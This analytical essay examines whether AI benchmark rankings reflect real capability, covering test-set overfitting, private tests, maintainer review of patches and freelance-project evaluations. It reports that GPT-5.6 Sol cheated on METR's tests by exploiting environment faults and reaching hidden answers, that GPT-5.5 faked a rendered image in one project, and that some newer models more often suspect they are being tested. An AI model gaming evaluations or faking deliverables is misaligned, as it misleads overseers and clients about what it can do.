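METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, had to decide how to count cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness, and in some cases it obtained hidden information about the expected answer.

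| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by this rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as successes makes the estimate about 24 times longer, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

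The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few very long tasks. According to Transformer, METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is extrapolated from much shorter tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts made this worse, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

None of the three ways of scoring the cheating attempts shows whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as failures makes the score too low if Sol took shortcuts on tasks it could have completed, as Opus 4.8 apparently often did in Cursor's study. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out would be fair only if Sol cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks.

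METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

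## Do rankings hold up on questions developers have not seen?

New questions can test whether a benchmark's scores hold up and whether the order of the models does. Suppose three models score 80%, 76% and 70% on a familiar benchmark. If they score 70%, 66% and 60% on new questions of the same kind, the old scores were misleading but the order was right. If instead the first model drops to 65% and the other two keep their original scores, the order was wrong too. The right order is enough for someone who only wants to pick the best model, but anyone who wants to know how capable the models are needs the scores to hold up.

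### How a test set wears out

A test can become misleading through use, even if nobody trains on its questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions like those on Kaggle. Participants receive the test questions without the answers, submit their predictions and see their score on a public leaderboard. They can then adjust their programs and try again. Kaggle bases the final ranking on a held-back part of the test, and posts on its forums report that some public scores were higher than the final ones.

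Some of this is luck. If a model can solve 80% of a certain kind of task, its score on a test of 500 such tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good versions will on average score 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 4.5 points. On new tasks, its score will drop back to about 80%.

The 4.5-point gain holds only if the versions succeed and fail independently. Versions of one model usually fail many of the same tasks, so luck produces a smaller gain. Two independent versions would get different results on 32% of the tasks. If two versions differ on only 8%, the gain halves to 2.2 points.

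Luck of this kind grows slowly with the number of versions. If a developer settles on k versions before seeing any scores, and the test has n tasks, then

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For 500 tasks and 100 versions, this guarantees with 95% confidence that no score is off by more than 9.1 points. For 10,000 versions, the limit is 11.4 points, only 2.3 points higher for a hundred times as many versions.

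The guarantee no longer applies once the developer uses earlier scores to design the next version. In an extreme case, a participant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 yes/no questions. The participant submits random answer sheets, flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets. After the flipping, each sheet is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

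| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best sheet | Expected score of the majority vote | Expected score of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 76% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt show that an ordinary leaderboard has this weakness, because its error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however often the participant submits, so they can learn much less from it. Blum and Hardt attacked both Kaggle's leaderboard and the Ladder with submissions designed to create as much bias as possible. Kaggle's scores quickly became less accurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

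The Ladder works less well if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The method also requires an organizer who keeps the answers secret. A company with its own copy of a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified can score thousands of checkpoints privately, and no leaderboard can limit what it learns from them.

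These are worst cases, and real participants may do far less damage. Blum and Hardt also examined the submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found little overfitting. The errors on its public leaderboard were generally no larger than chance would produce. That is only one competition, but the order of the models also stayed almost unchanged in a much larger retest of image classifiers.

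### New photographs for old tests

Before LLMs, the most closely watched AI benchmarks tested whether a program could name what a picture showed. Researchers had competed on two of them, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, for almost a decade, and many had tuned their programs directly on the test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each benchmark to find out how much of the progress carried over to new pictures.

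They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the original source, that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger collection of images, and two graduate students did the labelling. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000. They then tested a wide range of programs from the previous decade.

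| Test | Program | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
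| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

Every program scored lower on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress. The ranking stayed almost exactly the same, though, and the few changes near the top were between programs with nearly equal scores.

A drop like this can have several causes. Recht and colleagues separate them with a formula that, written in terms of a program's accuracy A, amounts to

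$$\text{drop} = (A_{\text{old test}} - A_{\text{old kind}}) + (A_{\text{old kind}} - A_{\text{new kind}}) + (A_{\text{new kind}} - A_{\text{new test}})$$

Here "old kind" means all the pictures that could have gone into the old test, and "new kind" means the same for the new test. The researchers call the first difference the adaptivity gap, which is overfitting to the old test pictures. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new pictures are harder. The third is the generalization gap, which is the luck of which new pictures went into the set. With 10,000 pictures, luck moves a score by about one point at most, with 95% confidence, so it can't explain the result.

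To test whether overfitting or harder pictures had lowered the scores, the researchers compared older and newer programs. Newer programs come after more years of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have made their scores drop the most. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on the old CIFAR-10 test to 1.7 points. The researchers also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder and that overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the lower scores.

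Whether newer programs lost more than older ones depends partly on how the loss is measured. The error rate of the newest program, which was also the best, nearly tripled on CIFAR-10, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The error rate of the oldest method in the table less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%, so the newest program lost the most in relative terms. Harder pictures could cause this without any overfitting, but a slope above 1 doesn't prove that there was no overfitting. The evidence that the order held is the same whichever measure is used.

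### Why language models are a harder case

The ImageNet result is reassuring mainly about overfitting through researchers' choices, such as which settings to keep, because the image classifiers learned from a fixed set of pictures separate from the test. An LLM learns from a large part of the public internet, which may include the test itself.

Slightly harder pictures affect every program in a similar way, but leaked questions help only the models that trained on them, and by different amounts, so they can move a weaker model past a stronger one. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-4 on HumanEval after training on reworded test tasks.

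*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) also retested language models on new questions, using GSM1k, a new counterpart to the school mathematics benchmark GSM-8K. School mathematics is easy for current models, so a retest from 2024 is little evidence about the present leaders. This kind of retest also doesn't detect the effect of practice on similar problems, because that practice helps on both the old and new questions.

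### More private tests in the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the most prominent recent attempt to rank models on questions they haven't seen. The company runs the tests itself and has replaced many of them during 2026. In early September, it doubled the weight of private tests to 40% in version 4.2 "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, released on 27 October, raised that weight to 60%. The 45% for version 4.3 in the following table is the sum of the private tests' weights in the company's published method.

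| Version | Month in 2026 | Weight of private tests | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | 20% | Harder versions of three tests |
| 4.2 | September | 40% | Added AA-Briefcase (office projects) and GDP.pdf (long documents) |
| 4.3 | September | 45% | Added AutomationBench-AA (business software) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5 | October | 60% | Added FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) and Terminal-Bench-Science |

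A test counts as "private" if either its questions or its answers are hidden. In version 4.2, for instance, the company counted the physics test CritPt as private because its solutions were secret.

Models with downloadable weights fell further behind in version 5. According to Artificial Analysis, the best of them trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, which put it seventh at best. The 12-point gap is Kimi's, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model whose weights people could already download scored 32.

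The Chinese technology site IT之家 argued in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that the new version of the index had removed points that companies had gained by optimizing for public question sets. This may be true of some companies, but the change in the index is weak evidence for it, because the tests also changed in many other ways.

By weight, version 5 of the index was 30% tests new to the index, 35% revised versions of older tests, and 35% unchanged tests. The new tests were also harder, and harder tests can widen gaps between models by themselves. For example, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 CritPt questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi 45%. If both could also solve the other 30, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set, and the gap would shrink from 16 points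 to 9.

Comparing each model with itself at different effort settings shows the same effect. In version 4.3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points higher at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, and in version 5 it scored 29 points higher. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference grew from 10 points to 20. Gaming is an unlikely explanation for these wider gaps because the training data is the same at every effort setting. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew by a similar amount, 9 points, but it quadrupled, while the effort gaps at most doubled. Harder tests may therefore not account for all of its growth.

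### Where Kimi lost its points

Multiplying the difference between two models' scores on each test by the test's weight shows how much each test contributes to the 12 points. Kimi's FrontierCode score is from IT之家, and the other scores are from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
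| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests together | Some | 50% | – | – | about 0.5 |

More than half of the gap comes from two tests that are not private. HLE-Diamond is a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test with public questions, so Kimi should have done relatively well on it if its earlier score came from memorizing public questions. Kimi's result on Terminal-Bench-Science is more consistent with the accusation. The tasks are public, but the test is only at version 0.1, so developers have probably had little time to practise for it.

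Kimi's coding results look more suspicious. Kimi came first among the measured models on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but was more than 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on the private FrontierCode. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot had trained Kimi heavily on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The gap could also arise because the two tests reward different things. A Terminal-Bench task counts as solved if its automated tests pass. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. A model could be good at making code work and still write changes that a maintainer would reject.

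Some closed models also scored low on FrontierCode. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 25.2%, slightly below the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 28%. With 132 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the differences among these four models are too small to rank them. All four are clearly behind the leading group, which scored between 42% and 46%.

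An earlier Kimi model provides some evidence that open-weight models can also do well on private tests. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis reported that it ranked first on AutomationBench-AA with 53%. The current version of the test uses 657 private tasks. If the July version also used private tasks, an open-weight model led every competitor on tasks its developer hadn't seen.

The ranking of closed models also changed. In version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 was first and GPT-6 Astra second. In version 5, Astra was second behind the newer Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 had fallen out of the top three. Changing the tests can evidently reverse the order of two leading models even when no one suspects either company of gaming.

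### A cleaner comparison

A better way to look for overfitting is to keep the same type of test and replace only the questions. Artificial Analysis came close to this with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and hallucination. For version 1.1, it removed the questions it had published as a sample and those that had become too easy, and wrote new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, and the median change was only 0.6 points.

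That is a small drop, and removing easy questions would lower scores even if no model had memorized anything. So the published sample apparently had not inflated most scores by much. The average drop is well above the median, though, which suggests that a few models lost considerably more than the rest and are worth investigating.

The company also published a new sample of questions, adjusted so that models perform about equally well on the public and private questions. If a future model does clearly better on the public ones, it has probably trained on them.

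Comparing whole versions of the index is much less informative. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of LLM designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. By early November, only 15 of the 110 models in his gallery had a score under version 5, too few to say how well the rankings hold across the field. New releases also keep changing the top of the rankings. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

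The index's stated margin of error only measures how much a score changes when the same model retakes the same tests. In January, VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis put the 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on running some models more than ten times. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests that month, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below.

### What private tests leave open

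Keeping a test private stops developers from downloading the questions, but they can still prepare for it. Testing a closed model exposes the questions to its developer, and developers know what kind of work the test involves. Artificial Analysis publishes a small example set for AA-Briefcase and describes the tools, time limits and grading in detail, so a developer can write its own tasks in the same format.

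Hidden questions don't prevent developers from tuning models to the grader either. In AA-Briefcase, language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge which of two submissions has the better analysis and presentation. The company uses three judges to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family. But a developer could still learn which traits these judges rate highly and train a model to produce them, much as one can tune a model to Arena voters. Models from developers with no judge on the panel, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, might also be at a disadvantage if each judge favours its own family's style.

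Private tests are often small, too. The hard part of CritPt has only 40 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of almost 8 points. Running each question five times reduces the randomness from the model's answers, but not from the choice of questions. Kimi's 16-point deficit on this test is therefore less certain than its deficit on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions.

### When benchmarks agree with each other

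Another way to check a ranking is to see whether models rank similarly on other benchmarks. If the same models do well in coding, mathematics and science, a single number per model can predict most of the scores. Statisticians call what this number measures a common factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this idea to place models on one scale. IT之家 reports that the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which covers models since November 2022, draws on Epoch's method.

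Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch equates this with four months of progress, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is useful evidence that a gap exists because it doesn't depend on the tests Artificial Analysis chose for version 5.

A common factor can explain much of the difference between models across the whole field but little of the difference among the leaders. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 8 points across all models, and luck and special strengths add independent variation with a standard deviation of 6 points on each benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. Among the leading models, the standard deviation of ability might be only 2 points. The correlation would then be 4/(4 + 36), or 0.1, so the two benchmarks'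 rankings of the leaders would barely correlate. The results of version 5 look similar. Six different models came first on at least one of its nine tests, and Opus 5.5, the overall leader, came first on only three.

Agreement across the whole field also doesn't show that the common factor is ability. A company with a large budget can train a better model and also build practice tasks for every popular benchmark, so its scores rise on all of them together. The invented example below compares the variances in a field where nobody practises with those in a field where practice and ability matter equally.

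| | Ability | Practice that helps on all benchmarks | Specific to one benchmark | Correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 64 | 0 | 36 | 0.64 |
| Ability and practice | 32 | 32 | 36 | 0.64 |

The benchmarks agree equally well in both fields, and an analysis of the scores would find the same common factor. But if a model's common score is 16 points above the average, its lead on tasks nobody had practised for would be the full 16 points in the first field and only 8 on average in the second, where half of the original lead comes from practice.

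Preparing models for benchmarks can increase the agreement between benchmark rankings. When Zhang and colleagues gave 61 models the same preparation for each benchmark, the benchmarks ranked the models more similarly than before. So if every large company prepares its models about equally for the same popular tests, the tests may produce similar rankings, and the scores may all be too high.

Adding more benchmarks of the same style would not help tell the two fields apart, because practice would raise those scores too. Researchers would need a test that practice does not affect, or they would need to know how much practice each model has had. Companies don't publish how much practice their models have had, and a new test is unaffected by practice only until developers start preparing for it.

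## Do higher-ranked models do better work outside tests?

A private test can stop a developer from training on the questions, but its tasks are usually still clear and have definite grading criteria. Much paid work is less clearly defined. Clients may not know exactly what they want, colleagues expect standards that nobody has written down, and part of the job can be deciding which problem to work on. A model can score well without any gaming and still be bad at such work.

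Benchmarks favour short, self-contained tasks because a program can grade them easily and consistently. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists easy grading and training to the test as separate reasons why AI does better on benchmarks than in real jobs.

Overfitting and lenient tests require different checks. If a developer has overfitted its model to a bug-fixing benchmark, trying the model on 500 new bugs will expose the problem, because it will do worse on them. But if the benchmark's automated tests accept clumsy code, they will accept it on the new bugs too, so someone has to read the code to find out. Reading the code would not expose overfitting, because a memorized fix can be excellent code.

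Skills that a test leaves out can also change the order of two models without any gaming. In this invented example, half of a job resembles the test and half doesn't:

| Model | Tested half | Untested half | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Ranked second | 74% | 56% | 65% |

If both halves draw on the same general ability, such reversals will be rare between models ranked far apart and more common between models ranked close together. People have to judge the models' work to see how often reversals happen.

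### Would maintainers merge the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches (proposed code changes) to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. The sample covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the 296 AI patches had passed the automated tests.

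The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect changing standards or taste. METR corrects for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even then, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the automated tests, and METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug.

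Contamination can't explain the gap, because a model that had memorized the original fix would have submitted code that a maintainer once accepted, which would have narrowed the gap.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. The 68% comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. METR also assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This was wrong for only one of the 27 tasks it checked, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct fixes. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and does not claim the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

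The study is much weaker evidence about progress. The maintainers' pass rate rose more slowly than the automated one, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' pass rate rose faster than the automated one.

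METR also estimated each model's time horizon, once by the automated tests and once by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
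| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first by both standards, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. But it also found that GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code, so some drop is plausible. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. With about 60 patches per model, each acceptance rate has a standard error of around 6 percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank the middle three models.

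FrontierCode grades code by whether maintainers would accept it. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks for it and wrote the grading criteria for their own projects.

### Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects from Upwork that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the model's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

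*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index and reported a rate of 2.5%, or six projects, for the best agent. By July 2026, the rates were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026), covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing.

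In November, Anthropic published a comparison that Hinchcliffe (2026) relays in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Its order matches that of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Automation rate | Projects, if all 240 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 20.8% | 50 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart, so they are effectively tied. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be luck, but the comparison is its own developer's, and the setup may have helped it. In July, the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable's tokens cost more.

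A 7-point lead on an index can correspond to twice as many finished projects because one serious mistake is enough to spoil a project. Suppose a project has ten steps that the model must all get right. A model that succeeds at each step 86% of the time would finish 22% of these projects, and one that succeeds 91.5% of the time would finish 41%.

The Center for AI Safety found that models did not succeed less often on projects that took professionals longer. Models could do in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The short length of most benchmark tasks may therefore matter less than the kinds of work they leave out.

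The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to changes in the setup. The original budget was $30 per project. By July, agents had more money, up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticized their work before they submitted it. Nobody has published results for the 2025 models in the new setup, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models.

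The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted this judge until it accepted about 3% of older models' projects, matching the human rate. On two new models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. Its ranking of all the models was still close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automatic grader can therefore rank models mostly correctly while greatly overstating how good they are.

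One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a judge can make a mistake. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake the picture. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current agents can't reliably operate that kind of software.

The index is only a sample of remote work and leaves out projects that require talking to the client or judging results over a long period. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but note that its tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained. A model could do well on all of them and still be unable to replace a freelancer who spends half the week finding out what clients want.

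### Research without an answer key

Much AI research doesn't come with a clear brief. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not have memorized the findings, which weren't public yet. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, graphics processors and $3,000 for running the model. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

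They rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. Both agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and a person had to fix only one software fault. Nine of the 11 researchers' collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

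The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but gave up on them too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later criticized, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

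The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though their complaints about weak evidence and unreadable prose don't depend on that preference. A bigger limitation is the sample of only two papers. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30%. An agent with a 30% chance on each paper would fail on both about half the time.

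The study also can't show whether higher-ranked models do better research. Opus 4.8 worked on both questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of them and ran into nearly all the same problems. That is too little evidence to rank the two models, and newer models have since overtaken both on public leaderboards.

Epoch AI has tested some of these newer models on work its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. The same two models had ranked highest in version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index. But work that meets 65% of the criteria may still be unusable. Hong (2026) later tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of them, including the two that led the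 Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Solutions to open problems

Some recent results suggest that high scores are not mostly due to test preparation. OpenAI says that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. These problems had no known answers that could have leaked to the models. Both models also rank near the top of public leaderboards, as one would expect if leaderboards track ability.

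These are the developers' own claims, and a list of successes doesn't show how often a model fails. Two solutions could come from four attempted problems or from 400. Unlike a lucky Arena score, a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. But anyone with a new problem needs the success rate to know what to expect, and measuring it requires a fixed list of problems on which others can count the failures.

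Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form that a program can check line by line. Hinchcliffe says roughly 1,000 agents were involved. This is an enormous technical task, but mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier, and the agents could use the program to check whether each step was valid. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves which experiments were worth doing, so their failure at research is compatible with this success at formalization.

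According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, although many uncertainties remain. That would be a large practical benefit even if the models can't do research alone, since people can choose the questions and leave the engineering to agents. METR found the opposite in early 2025, when AI tools slowed open-source developers down even though the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. The models and the workers differ between the two findings, so they don't measure a trend, but they do show that a benchmark score reveals little about time saved.

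Anthropic warns that tests are becoming a less reliable guide to behaviour. Denar quotes the company as reporting that suspicion of being tested appears more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of its other recent models, which makes it harder to judge how these two will perform in real conditions.

### Telling close rivals apart

Human judgement is expensive, so studies that rely on it tend to be small. The following figures assume that people accept about half of each model's work and that the results for the two models are independent. A lead of two standard errors counts as clearly more than luck.

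| Tasks per model | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| 60 (similar to METR's study) | 18 points |
| 240 (the Remote Labor Index) | 9 points |
| 2,200 | 3 points |

Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because they tend to fail the same hard ones, but not precise enough to separate models that are a point or two apart. At the lower acceptance rates of July 2026, a model needed a lead of about 5 points on the Remote Labor Index to be distinguishable from another. Fable 5 had a large enough lead over Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 did not have one over GPT-5.5, which had completed only five fewer projects. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for these rates, so its numbered table makes such differences look more meaningful than they are.

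Even a real lead may not matter for easy work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks but considers it no appreciable improvement on Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses. This is one commentator's opinion, but it is compatible with Fable 5.2's large lead on freelance projects. A stronger model can improve little on routine requests if the weaker one already handles 98% of them correctly.

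## What would make rankings harder to game?

Having professionals judge every new model's work would cost too much, so people will keep comparing models by public rankings. Researchers have proposed many ways to make these rankings harder to game, and the most detailed proposals concern the Arena.

### Five proposals for the Arena

Singh and colleagues sent Arena five proposals before they published their study. The table compares them with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This version is undated, but it is probably newer than the April 2026 version because it also covers the site's agent mode.

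| Proposal | Arena's latest policy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every submitted model's score permanently | Only the company receives an anonymous variant's score | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No number, only the limits of the system | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No shares | No |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances for public models, with adjustments | Partly |
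| List all retired models | A public list | Yes |

The fifth proposal responded to a gap in the Arena's records. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively stopped appearing in battles, but the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley-Terry model compares two models through the opponents that connect them. If two groups of models never meet, the votes contain no information about the gap between the groups. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models. The ranking was correct when any model could meet any other, but four models got the wrong rank when the pairings were restricted. The simulation is an extreme case, since the real Arena has far more models and votes to connect them.

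Singh and colleagues propose retiring the bottom 30% of each group. That could mean dropping a proprietary model while keeping weaker open ones, and volunteers would vote on models that few people want to use. Arena's own criteria have become vaguer. Under the rule that Singh and colleagues criticised, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models or if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. The current policy only gives examples of reasons for retiring a model, so outsiders can now see which models are gone but can't check whether Arena applied a consistent rule.

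For sampling, Singh and colleagues want the Arena to use a rule that its founders proposed in 2024. It gives each pair of models a priority proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

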